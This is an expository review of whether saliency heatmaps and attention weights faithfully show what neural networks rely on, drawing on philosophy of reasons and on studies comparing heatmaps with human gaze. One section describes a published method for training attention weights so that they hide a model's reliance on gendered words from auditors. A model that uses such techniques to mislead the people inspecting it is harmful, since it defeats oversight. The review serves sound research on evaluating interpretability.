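The loan test measured only predicted risk. Changing an applicant's recorded features could get the loan approved without making the applicant more likely to repay it. Haufe and colleagues give this warning about such recommendations in general.

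Shapley values that are true to the data do not solve the suppressor problem either. Suppose that knowing x₁ alone raises the expected value of z from 0 to 0.6, and knowing both inputs shows that z is 1. Then x₂ adds nothing if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2. The credit is reasonable, since x₂ helps to reveal z, but a reader could still mistake x₂ for a sign of the disease.

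Haufe and colleagues' better argument is that even someone interested only in the model needs to know about the data. If x₁ and x₂ were unrelated, the weights 1 and −1 would combine two separate pieces of evidence. When both inputs contain the same noise, the same weights cancel it, leaving a single piece of evidence. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex might be using a link between sex and past performance ratings, or removing the effect of sex from some other measure. A regulator would want to know which, but a heatmap would look the same in both cases.

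Clark and colleagues raise this possibility for their watermarks. A network might respond to a watermark to cancel its effect on the rest of the picture, without treating it as a sign of a dog. Networks trained on pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs did equally well whether the watermark in the test photographs was a useful hint, useless or absent. A heatmap that highlights the watermark could come from a network that harmlessly cancels its effect or from one that has learned a bad shortcut.

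So the reply works for the narrow question of whether an input affects the output, but it does not help a doctor who wants to know whether a highlighted area is a sign of disease.

### Reasons that favour and reasons that move

Wind can cause a door to close, but the door has no reason to close. Philosophers also use "reason" both for a consideration that favours a conclusion, whether or not anyone takes it into account, and for a consideration that moved someone to act. Suppose a juror has heard convincing DNA evidence but votes "guilty" because she dislikes the defendant. The evidence is a reason for her verdict only in the first sense, since it was her dislike that moved her.

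The philosopher Donald Davidson took up this difference in his 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*. He held that someone's reason for an action consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The juror might want to convict the guilty and believe that the evidence proves guilt. She might also want to hurt a man she dislikes and believe that convicting him would do so. Both pairs make sense of her vote, so that alone doesn't determine which one she acted on. Davidson argued that her reason is the one that caused her vote.

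Opponents objected that a cause must be independent of its effect, but the desire to convict is connected to convicting by meaning. Davidson answered that connections of meaning hold between descriptions of events, and that one event can cause another however the two are described. For example, "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by meaning alone, but the event it describes still caused the fire.

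A more serious difficulty is that a desire and a belief can cause an action without being the reason for it. Davidson himself later gave the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and who knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief cause him to let go, but they are not his reason for letting go. To be his reason, they would have to cause it in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what that way is.

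This problem does not undermine the claim that a reason someone acts on must at least be a cause. If something similar is true of networks, experiments can rule out a proposed reason but cannot establish one without further evidence. Someone who sees a highlighted beak knows that beaks are good evidence of birds, and may assume that the network used this evidence. That assumption would be wrong if changing the beak, alone or combined with other changes, made no difference to the output. If it did make a difference, the beak might still have affected the output through something irrelevant, such as its brightness.

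### One place, many properties

A heatmap marks a region of an image without identifying which property of that region was the reason for the output. A beak has a shape, a colour, a sharp edge and a position in the frame, and covering it with a grey patch removes all of these at once. Rudin's heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly identical, which is compatible with two explanations. The dog's eyes might have raised the score for "husky" while a pale line along its muzzle raised the score for "flute", or the method might have responded mainly to edges, whatever the label.

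A heatmap is more informative when it marks something clearly unrelated to the label. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues described a classifier, of an older type than deep networks, that was good at recognising horses in a standard collection of photographs. LRP heatmaps highlighted a photographer's tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse after the researchers removed the tag, and its output for a picture of a car changed to "horse" after they pasted the tag onto it.

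The heatmap led the researchers to the tag, and the experiments confirmed its effect on the classifier. Unlike a pure suppressor, the tag was also informative about the label, because it was correlated with horses in the collection. The experiments did not show whether the classifier responded to the letters or only to fine pale strokes near the edge of the picture. If the classifier had relied on saddles instead, the heatmap would have marked the middle of the horse, and probably nobody would have suspected a problem.

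Finding which property caused the output requires changing one property while keeping the rest the same, either in the picture or inside the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example in which researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an internal feature associated with Texas. When they replaced that feature with one for California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A heatmap over the question might have highlighted "Dallas", but it would not have shown that the model got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas.

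### Does a classifier have reasons at all?

On Davidson's definition, a classifier has reasons only if it has desires and beliefs, which few people would attribute to a network that labels birds. Robert Brandom's work suggests a further objection. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, but Brandom denies that it has the concept of red, because it does not understand what follows from something being red or what would count against it. A person who says "It's a bird, because it has a beak" can defend the claim, or withdraw it on learning that the beak is cardboard, but an image classifier that produces a score for "bird" can do neither.

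Other philosophers require less for a system to have reasons. Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute beliefs and reasons to a system if doing so lets us predict its behaviour reliably. On Fred Dretske's more specific account, an internal state can serve as a reason if it came to influence behaviour through learning, because of what it indicates. Training can produce something like this. If filters that respond to beaks came to raise the score for "bird" because beaks and birds appeared together in the training photographs, then the fact that beaks indicate birds helps to explain the output, and nothing similar is true of the wind and the door.

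Experiments on a network can support an account like Dretske's without settling whether the network has beliefs. Šekrst and Geld discuss a language model whose choices changed when researchers altered an internal state associated with which answers would be rewarded. This shows that the state affects the choices, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, since each would respond to the alteration in the same way.

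The disagreement is largely about how much to require of a reason. Brandom's requirements concern giving and accepting justifications, so no heatmap could show that an image classifier meets them. Researchers can investigate whether a classifier meets Dretske's requirements by finding out which property it detects, whether detecting that property changes the output, and whether the property was correlated with the label in training. By Dretske's standard, the photographer's tag could well have been the classifier's reason for "horse", and it was a good reason within that collection of photographs.

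## Do attention weights show what a transformer relies on?

As a transformer processes text or an image, it computes attention weights, which are numbers summing to one that determine how much information it takes from each position. Unlike a gradient heatmap, which is calculated separately, attention weights are part of the calculation that produces the answer. Researchers therefore often colour each word by its weight and treat the result as a picture of which words mattered.

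### From translation to the transformer

The mechanism comes from machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed a whole sentence into a single list of numbers, called a vector, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector for every word of the source sentence. Before producing each word of the translation, their network scores how well every source vector matches the current state of the translation. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

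weight of a position = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all positions

If two positions score 2.2 and 0, their weights are about 0.9 and 0.1. The network multiplies each source vector by its weight, adds the results and uses the sum to choose the next word. This method raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

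The weights also made linguistic sense. When the network translated "European Economic Area" into French, it gave most weight to "Area" when producing "zone", even though French reverses the word order. For the "l'" in "l'homme", it put weight on both "the" and "man", as it should, because the French article depends on the noun. Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that the weights show which source words were more important for each translated word. But the vector for "Area" came from recurrent networks that read the sentence one word at a time in both directions, so it also contained information about the other words.

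Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks and built the transformer around attention. Each position now has three vectors, called a query, a key and a value:

score of position j for position i = (query of i · key of j) ÷ √(number of entries in a key)

output at position i = sum over all positions j of (weight of j × value of j)

The dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products, so the score is high when the query and the key point in similar directions. Softmax again turns the scores into weights. The query and the keys therefore determine how much of each position's value goes into the mixture.

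Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads. The original model had eight heads in each of the six layers that read the source sentence, so those layers produced 48 grids of weights per sentence. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that the weights might make models easier to interpret, because many heads had patterns that resembled the sentence's structure.

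### A large weight on a small value

A weight does not measure a contribution by itself, because the network multiplies it by a value vector. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.9 and a value of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of length 5:

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The position with the smaller weight adds more than five times as much to the sum as the position that a heatmap of the weights would highlight.

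The length of a value vector doesn't show how much the output relies on that position either. Suppose two positions have weights 0.9 and 0.1 and values (0.1, 0) and (0, 5), so that the weighted sum is (0.09, 0.5). If the class score depends only on the second entry of the sum, the position with the small weight supplies all of it. If the score depends only on the first entry, that position has no effect, even though its value vector is much longer. The effect of a weight on the output therefore depends on the value it multiplies and on everything the network does afterwards.

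### The 2019 dispute

The best-known tests of attention weights used simpler networks than transformers, with one attention layer on top of a recurrent encoder. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if the weights explained the output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output.

To test for agreement, they ranked the words of each text by weight, by gradient and by how far the output changed when they left a word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also tried a much simpler encoder that processes every word separately. These are some of the averages:

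| Task | Weights and gradients, recurrent encoder | Weights and leaving words out, recurrent encoder | Weights and gradients, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews classified as negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts classified as baseball, not hockey | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records classified as diabetic | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

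Jain and Wallace acknowledged that noise from a long tail of irrelevant words could lower these figures. But that noise should also have affected the simple encoder, where agreement was much better. They suspected that the recurrent encoder lowered agreement, because it lets every word influence every vector, while the heatmap assigns each vector's weight to a single word.

Low agreement between attention weights and other attribution methods doesn't show which is wrong. Chaszczewicz reports an objection by Neely and colleagues that such a comparison assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal. Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of attribution methods, so attention's low agreement with the others is not unusual.

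In their other test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight, and the network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights among the words 100 times changed the output by a median of 0.006. A computer search also found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the output at 0.01. Similar alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was records classified as diabetic, where changing the weights changed the output, probably because a few words are strong evidence of diabetes.

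Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of rearranging them. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the network's label changed. In networks that weighted the sentences of a review or a question, they compared removing the highest weight with removing a random one. Removing the highest weight usually had the larger effect. But on each of four datasets, in at least 84 per cent of cases, neither removal changed the label. They suggest that this is partly because several sentences often carry the same evidence, which is the problem of overdetermination again.

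They then removed items one after another until the label changed. In 10 of the 16 networks with an encoder, ordering the removals by gradient instead of attention weight changed the label with fewer removals on most texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. This comparison somewhat favours gradients, because a gradient has a sign and can identify items that support the chosen label, while an item with a high weight may count against it. Still, someone who highlights a word to explain a label normally means that the word supported it.

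The encoder again made a large difference. Labels changed after fewer removals when the encoder mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and after fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, the weights ranked items about as well as gradients or better.

### What the alternative weights prove

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that component and searched for new weights separately for each text, so no trained network had produced the weights they found. The average film review in their data has 179 words, which gives the search 179 weights to adjust and only one output number to preserve, so it is unsurprising that alternatives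 existed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all by retraining the networks with all the attention weights forced to be equal. On the baseball and hockey posts, the F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. This task had the weakest correlations in the table above. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. When a network does just as well with equal weights on a task, there is no reason to expect the learned weights to explain its predictions.

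To make the search for alternatives fairer, they trained whole networks to match the original outputs while producing weights as different as possible. One such network scored 0.906 on film reviews, about the same as the original, and its weights differed by an average of 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. So a trained network can produce quite different weights without losing accuracy, although the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Merely restarting training from different random numbers also changed the weights considerably for records classified as not diabetic.

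They then gave different sets of weights to a small network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned, 0.905 with the original network's weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to weight words differently from the original. The original weights therefore contain information about which words help to predict the label.

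That result shows that the highlighted words are informative, but not that the original network relied on them, because the small network is a different network. Remove-and-retrain has the same limitation. Similarly, the networks trained to differ don't prove that attention weights fail to show reliance. Two networks that give the same answers with different attention weights may really work differently, and each set of weights could correctly show what its own network relies on.

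The answer also seems to depend on the task. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that weights were essential to explaining models that compare two texts, such as a question and a passage. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to train networks with different weights on such tasks, although the method had worked for classification. This makes sense because which part of a passage matters depends on the question. But failing to find alternative weights is weak evidence that none exist, and Jain and Wallace's correlations were low for questions about news articles too.

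### Weights trained to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a dishonest developer could hide what a network uses. They chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty during training:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total weight on the forbidden words)

The constant λ scales the penalty, which is 0.69λ when half the attention weight falls on forbidden words and 0.01λ when 1 per cent does. The penalty applies only to the attention weights, so the network can still use those words in another way.

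In one task, networks classified short biographies as those of surgeons or other physicians. Most of the surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers had exaggerated the imbalance so that words such as "she" and "Mr" would help predict the occupation. A recurrent network was right 96.4 per cent of the time and gave these words 50.3 per cent of its attention weight. When training penalized attention to these words, their weight fell to 0.08 per cent and the accuracy did not change. A network trained on biographies without gendered words reached only 93.3 per cent, so the penalized network was evidently still using them.

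The method also worked on BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. In the final layer's classification step, the largest weight that any head gave to the gendered words fell from 99.7 per cent to less than 0.001 per cent, while accuracy went from 97.2 to 97.1 per cent. The method worked less well on film reviews padded with an irrelevant sentence, where the simpler networks, though not BERT, lost much of their accuracy.

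Three graduate students then looked at 50 biographies with the words highlighted by attention weight. They thought gender had influenced 66 per cent of the ordinary network's answers and none of the penalized network's. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the penalized network's misleading highlights 2.67 for trustworthiness, not far below the 3.00 they gave the ordinary network's. Three people is a very small sample, but they clearly could not tell that the highlights were misleading.

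Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways networks got around the penalty. In a task where pronouns alone determined the label, they set the weights on the pronouns to zero after training. The recurrent network was still right more than 99 per cent of the time, because its encoder had copied the information into the vectors of neighbouring words. A network without an encoder fell to about 50 per cent. It could not copy information between words, so it had learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their tiny weights, as in the earlier example of 0.1 × 5.

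These experiments show that training can move the attention weights when it is rewarded for doing so, but they don't show how often ordinary training does this. Mixing and unequal vectors do occur in ordinary networks, however, and a transformer has more of both than the networks in the 2019 dispute.

### Why raw weights mislead in deep transformers

An attention weight applies to a position in a particular layer, not to a word. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "film" may already contain information from "wonderful" and "not". By the twelfth layer, a high weight on that position could reflect any of the three words, so a heatmap that colours "film" may show the right position even when the model is using information from another word.

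Attention weights also leave out residual connections, the skip connections mentioned earlier, which add a layer's input to its output. A transformer has one around every attention step, so a position keeps its own vector even if its attention weight on itself is zero. The weights also omit the layers between attention steps, which transform each position separately.

Softmax also forces the weights to sum to one, even when a head has nothing useful to pass on, and much of the weight often lands on positions with little relevant content. Kobayashi and colleagues found in 2020 that BERT gives large weights to the markers that separate sentences, but the value vectors there are small, so they add little to the sum. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues found that large language models put a lot of weight on the first few positions of a text, regardless of the words there. Removing those positions ruined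 the model's predictions, but replacing their contents with line breaks made little difference.

Something similar happens with images. Darcet and colleagues reported in 2023 that large vision transformers reuse some plain background patches to store information about the whole picture. A weight map can then have a bright spot on empty sky. The network may well use the vector at that position, but not because of anything visible there.

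### Rollout, norms and gradients

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, follows the mixing back to the input. It treats each layer as half attention and half residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

mixing in a layer = ½ × (attention weights averaged over heads) + ½ × (each position's own vector)

Suppose a text has two words, A and B. In the first layer, position A gives a weight of 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to B, and position B gives all its weight to itself. In the second layer, position A gives 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to B, and the network classifies the text from the result. The same weights then support three different answers:

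| How the weights are read | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Both layers, without residual connections | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Attention rollout | 0.57 | 0.43 |

In the middle row, A's share is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. With rollout, position A retains a weight of 0.6 in the first layer and 0.95 in the second, so its share is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Rollout accounts for mixing, but it assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection. It also ignores the size of the values and uses no class score, so it gives the same heatmap for "cat" and "dog".

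Norm-based analysis, the method behind Kobayashi and colleagues' result, deals with size. It replaces each weight with the length of the weighted vector:

contribution of a position = length of (weight × transformed value)

In the earlier example, this gives 0.09 and 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. It correctly discounts the separators in BERT. But a length has no direction, so it can't show whether the rest of the network uses the vector or which label the vector supports.

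Gradients can tie an attention heatmap to a particular label. Serrano and Smith ranked items by each attention weight multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Removing items in this order often changed the label after slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradients alone. In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf extended a similar idea to whole transformers. Their method multiplies gradients by relevance scores like those of LRP, drops the negative products, averages over the heads and multiplies the results across layers, as rollout does. It can produce different heatmaps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph.

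This brings back the problems of gradient and relevance methods. A gradient still describes only the effect of a tiny change, and dropping negative values, as guided backpropagation also does, removes evidence against the label. In 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed reported poor scores for integrated gradients on GPT-2, and *Playing the Network Backward* reported LRP heatmaps that were partly unchanged after a vision transformer was randomized. Neither test used Chefer and colleagues' method, but both are reasons to test it on the model in question before relying on it.

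### When the weights match the effects

A recent study of fake speech shows that the same network's weights can pass such a test in one setting and fail it in another. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) examines a detector for two kinds of attack on voice-recognition systems (synthetic speech and replayed recordings of a real person). The detector takes vectors from 13 layers of WavLM, a large transformer trained on speech. Six groups of hand-designed measurements, such as irregularities in the voice and the frequency response of the recording equipment, supply the queries. This produces a 6-by-13 grid of weights that appears to show which layers each group draws on.

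The grid was stable, with an average correlation of 0.99 between versions that Won recomputed from random resamples of the recordings. To test whether it also reflected what the detector relied on, Won removed one layer at a time from the attention step and measured how much the detector's error rate rose. For replayed recordings, removing layers with larger weights tended to raise the error rate more, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is indistinguishable from zero with only 13 layers.

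Won also switched off the branch that uses the measurements and the attention weights, leaving the detector with a plain average of the 13 layers. The error rate rose from 2.00 to 2.76 per cent for replayed recordings but fell from 2.19 to 1.52 per cent for synthetic speech. The weights therefore tracked importance for replayed recordings, where the attention branch helped, but not for synthetic speech. A weight describes how much of something enters the mixture, and later layers may use the mixture well, badly or not at all.

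The evidence for this pattern is thin because it comes from one detector trained once, and the p-value of 0.03 would narrowly miss the usual threshold after correcting for two tests. Won also measured changes in the error rate rather than in the output. A layer could move the scores for synthetic speech up and down a great deal without raising the error rate, or could even harm detection, and a large weight on it would still correctly reflect its influence. The study is better evidence that stability does not imply faithfulness than that the weights were irrelevant for synthetic speech.

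Attention weights are reasonable evidence of what a network relies on when the vectors they multiply have mixed little with each other and are similar in size, and when the network performs clearly worse with equal weights. The simple encoders of 2019 came close to meeting these conditions. A deep transformer normally doesn't, so its weights are better treated as suggestions about where to intervene. Attention weights also lose most of their value as evidence if the developer had a motive to manipulate them.

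The right intervention depends on the question. Setting the attention weight on a pronoun to zero tests only whether the network uses the vector at that position in that layer. To test whether it uses the word itself, one can replace "she" with "he" in the text. In Pruthi and colleagues' recurrent network, blocking the pronouns' positions hardly affected accuracy, even though the labels depended entirely on the pronouns. An auditor who tested only the weights would have wrongly concluded that the network did not rely on gender.

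## Do heatmaps match where people look?

Researchers have compared heatmaps and attention weights with records of where people look. If heatmaps reliably matched gaze, they would at least show what draws a person's eye, though the match would not make them faithful to the model.

### How to score a match

Researchers usually score a heatmap by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with the human map. Some use a rank correlation, which ignores how sharply a map concentrates on its highest points.

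Both scores are sensitive to small shifts. Suppose a heatmap marks only the fifth of ten pixels in a row, and the gaze map marks only the sixth. The maps nearly agree, but their correlation is −0.11. If we blur both maps by replacing each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the correlation rises to 0.52. Some blurring is reasonable, because eye trackers are imprecise and people see detail over a small area. But choosing the amount of blur that gives the best score could overstate the match, so researchers should check the choice on other images.

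People tend to look towards the middle of a picture, so a heatmap with just a central blob will also correlate with most gaze maps. A measure called shuffled AUC corrects for this. Each place where people looked in this picture is paired with a place where they looked in a different one, and the score is how often the heatmap gives the higher value to the place from this picture. A central blob scores about 0.5, the same as guessing, because both places tend to be near the centre.

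Finally, people don't look at exactly the same places as one another. Some researchers therefore divide by the agreement between people:

relative agreement = correlation between heatmap and human map ÷ correlation between two groups of people

If these correlations are 0.25 and 0.66, the relative agreement is 0.38, or 38 per cent of the human ceiling.

### Early comparisons

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, studied networks that answer questions about photographs. About 800 online workers saw blurred photographs, each with a question and its answer, and used a mouse to sharpen the regions someone would need to see to answer the question. The study did not track eye movements. In a pilot study, other people answered almost as accurately from these partly sharpened pictures (78.7 per cent) as from the originals (80.0 per cent).

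Das and colleagues then computed rank correlations between the human maps and several others:

| Map | All human maps | Off-centre human maps only |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical co-attention network | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Gaze-prediction model, without the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

The gaze-prediction model matched the human maps nearly twice as well as the networks did, although it was not given the question. Its maps were close to a plain central blob, with a correlation of 0.877. The blob had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps, which was also higher than either network's.

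The last column leaves out every human map that correlated positively with the blob. On the remaining maps, the co-attention network was ahead, but only weakly. Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, object that this way of removing the centre bias distorts the sample, because a map that favours the centre is bound to do badly when only off-centre cases remain. They also consider mouse records less reliable than eye tracking.

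One study compared networks' attention maps with eye-tracking records using shuffled AUC, which corrects for viewers' tendency to look at the centre and gives 0.5 for chance. For networks that recognise actions in film clips, attention maps learned without gaze data scored between 0.64 and 0.71, while human gaze maps scored between 0.88 and 0.92. The networks' maps therefore matched gaze better than a preference for the centre would explain, but much less closely than the human maps did.

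In *Do Humans Look Where Deep Convolutional Neural Networks “Attend”?*, Ebrahimpour, Falandays and colleagues tracked the eyes of 15 students who looked at 200 photographs for five seconds each and named as many objects as they could. The researchers scored each heatmap by its average absolute difference from the gaze map. Class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, came closest, but no method matched gaze particularly well.

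The task made a good match unlikely because people were looking for all the objects, while the standard heatmaps tended to highlight only one. The measure can also give a blank heatmap a lower error than one that marks where people looked. For example, if a gaze map has a value of 1 in one of ten cells and 0 in the rest, a blank heatmap has an error of 0.1, while a heatmap that marks the right cell and two others has an error of 0.2.

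van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared 45 observers with three networks. They divided each photograph into 16 blocks and checked whether Grad-CAM's highest value fell in the block where people looked during their first 150 milliseconds on the image. It did so for 11.67 per cent of images with ResNet-18 and for 17.14 per cent with vNet, a network whose filters cover areas that grow from layer to layer, as they do in the brain's visual pathway. Chance would be 6.25 per cent.

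But chance is too easy a comparison here. Nearly all the average fixations fell in the four central blocks, so picking one of those at random would match almost a quarter of the time, more often than either network did. vNet's advantage may exist only because its highest values were mostly near the centre. The heatmaps were also coarse, at 7 by 7 cells for ResNet-18 and 4 by 4 for vNet. The third network, a ResNet-18 with extra training on a large photograph collection, recognised objects more accurately than people did, but its heatmaps were the worst match for where people looked.

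### Six human measures on 25 images

The most thorough comparison is by Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*. They used only 25 images but mapped each one in six ways:

- how recognisable people found small patches of it;
- how well people noticed that a dot on it had moved;
- where people placed a dot from memory, with each person's answer becoming the next person's starting point;
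- where people looked when viewing it freely;
- where they looked when searching for a particular object;
- where they looked when judging what stood out.

Only the last three are gaze maps, and they came from an earlier eye-tracking study. Correlations between the six kinds of map ranged from 0.14 to 0.86, and the memory maps were the least like the gaze maps. The researchers also calculated the weighted combination that captured the most of what the six had in common, and it accounted for 53.3 per cent of their variation.

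The researchers compared these maps with heatmaps from five network designs, ranging from AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, to a vision transformer. The methods included three forms of guided backpropagation and three methods related to CAM. They also tested networks with built-in attention modules, which learn a map and use it to weight the network's features. For each method and network, they chose the amount of blur that gave the best match.

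The highest correlation with the shared map was 0.71, from guided backpropagation on AlexNet, smoothed as in SmoothGrad. The same heatmaps correlated less well with the individual measures, at 0.36 to 0.65, so 0.71 does not measure the match with gaze alone. The result does not seem to come from overfitting the blur, since blur chosen on 12 of the images gave the same correlation on the other 13.

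Averaged over networks, the correlation with the shared map was 0.51 for guided backpropagation, 0.38 for built-in attention modules and 0.27 for the CAM family. The modules did worse than guided backpropagation even within the same basic design, so designing a component to imitate attention evidently did not make its map more human-like. In one version of ResNet-110, the built-in module's map correlated at 0.31, while smoothed guided backpropagation on the ordinary version reached 0.68.

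Langlois and colleagues then used the maps to hide parts of the images. In one experiment, 3,600 people saw greyscale photographs with about half the area masked for 200 milliseconds, then chose the words that best described each photograph. Some photographs had a mask made from their own heatmap, and others had a rotated mask made from a different photograph's heatmap. For all three heatmap methods tested, people did better when the mask came from the photograph's own heatmap. With those masks, they did best when the heatmap was made with smoothed guided backpropagation rather than Grad-CAM or its relative Score-CAM.

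The other experiment masked images with the human maps and tested the networks. It measured how far the network's original label fell in its ranking of possible labels:

score = number of labels ÷ (new rank of the original label + number of labels)

With 1,000 labels, a label that stays in first place scores 0.999, and one that falls to 250th scores 0.8. Correct masks gave higher scores than masks from other images for all six human measures. The difference tended to be larger for recognisability ratings than for gaze maps, so the places people could recognise affected the networks' output more than the places people looked at.

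Both experiments intervened on the images, and their results support the conclusion that some of the same regions are informative to people and networks. They are weaker evidence that the heatmaps are faithful, because neither experiment masked an image according to a network's own heatmap and then tested that network. A mask from a different photograph is also an easy baseline to beat, because it may reveal an empty patch of sky. A mask based on edges detected in the same photograph would have been a harder baseline.

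### Why did guided backpropagation match people best?

Guided backpropagation produces the heatmaps that best match where people look, which is odd because those heatmaps depend so little on what a network has learned. It is the method whose heatmaps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized in a test on ordinary photographs.

The obvious explanation is that both the heatmaps and the human maps follow the structure of the image. In a photograph of a boat on a calm lake, most of the edges belong to the boat. Guided backpropagation partly copies the image, so blurring its heatmap leaves a bright patch over the boat. People look at the boat too, perhaps because it is the meaningful part of the scene. The two maps would then agree even if the network doesn't select parts of the image the way a person does.

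Some of the results fit this account. Langlois and colleagues report that heatmaps predicted the human maps "just as well as" two models designed for that purpose without a neural network. One finds places that differ from their surroundings, and the other finds regions enclosed by a boundary. If these models do equally well, matching the human maps doesn't require anything a classifier learned.

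The choice of heatmap method explained 35.9 per cent of the variation in how well the heatmaps matched where people looked, and the network's design explained 25.3 per cent. The photographs used for training explained only 1.5 per cent, although one collection showed scenes and the other two showed objects. Training could still matter, because all three collections may produce similar filters for edges and shapes.

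Running guided backpropagation on an untrained AlexNet and comparing the result with the same human maps would directly test whether training contributed to the correlation. If the correlation stayed near 0.7, the image and the network's design would be enough to explain it, while a sharp fall would mean that training had contributed. All 14 networks listed in the appendix had been trained, so the study's results are consistent with either explanation. Training did change guided backpropagation's heatmaps on Yona and Greenfeld's specially designed tasks, which is a reason not to assume the answer here.

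The CAM family's low score does not necessarily show a fault in the methods. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for one label, but people did not have to justify that label in any of the six human tasks. A heatmap that correctly marked the one detail the network used could therefore match the human maps poorly.

### Do more accurate networks look more human?

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) tested 84 networks against maps from two online games in which one player reveals parts of a photograph so that a partner can recognise it. The maps therefore show what people think is important, not where they look. Players tended to choose animals' faces and the useful parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel.

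Fel and colleagues used plain gradient heatmaps and divided their rank correlations with human maps by the agreement between people, which was 0.66. DenseNet121 had the highest agreement, at 38 per cent of the human level. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8 per cent, but its agreement was only 22 per cent, no higher than that of BagNet33, which had an accuracy of 63 per cent.

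The average of the human maps, used for every photograph, matched people better than half of the networks did. This is the centre bias again, and a reason to give little weight to small differences between networks.

In the larger of the two games, the partner was a network, VGG-16, so players may have learned to reveal what helped VGG-16 rather than what would help a person. But the trade-off also appeared on 200 photographs from the other game, in which both players were human.

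Noisier gradients in newer networks could also explain the trade-off between accuracy and similarity to people. To look beyond heatmaps, Fel and colleagues also had 199 people decide whether briefly shown pictures contained an animal when only some of the important pixels were visible. They report the same trade-off there. Noisy gradients are therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, because this experiment compares how people and networks use the visible pixels.

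*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the conclusion that the trade-off holds across all three datasets. The networks were trained mainly to classify photographs, and a different kind of training might change the result.

### Training without labels, and reading

In self-supervised training, a network learns from images without labels. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa compared human gaze with the attention weights of vision transformers trained this way. They found that some attention heads came to resemble gaze without any gaze data, often marking faces, while others covered whole figures or the background. Vision transformers trained with labels had more scattered attention.

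The result shows that a network can develop human-like maps without being taught where people look. It also shows how much the choice of head matters, since some heads in the same network produce maps that resemble gaze and others mark what viewers ignore. A researcher who displays only the head closest to gaze has chosen its map for its resemblance to human gaze, not for its effect on the output. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) uses such maps in a classifier modelled on saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make between fixations.

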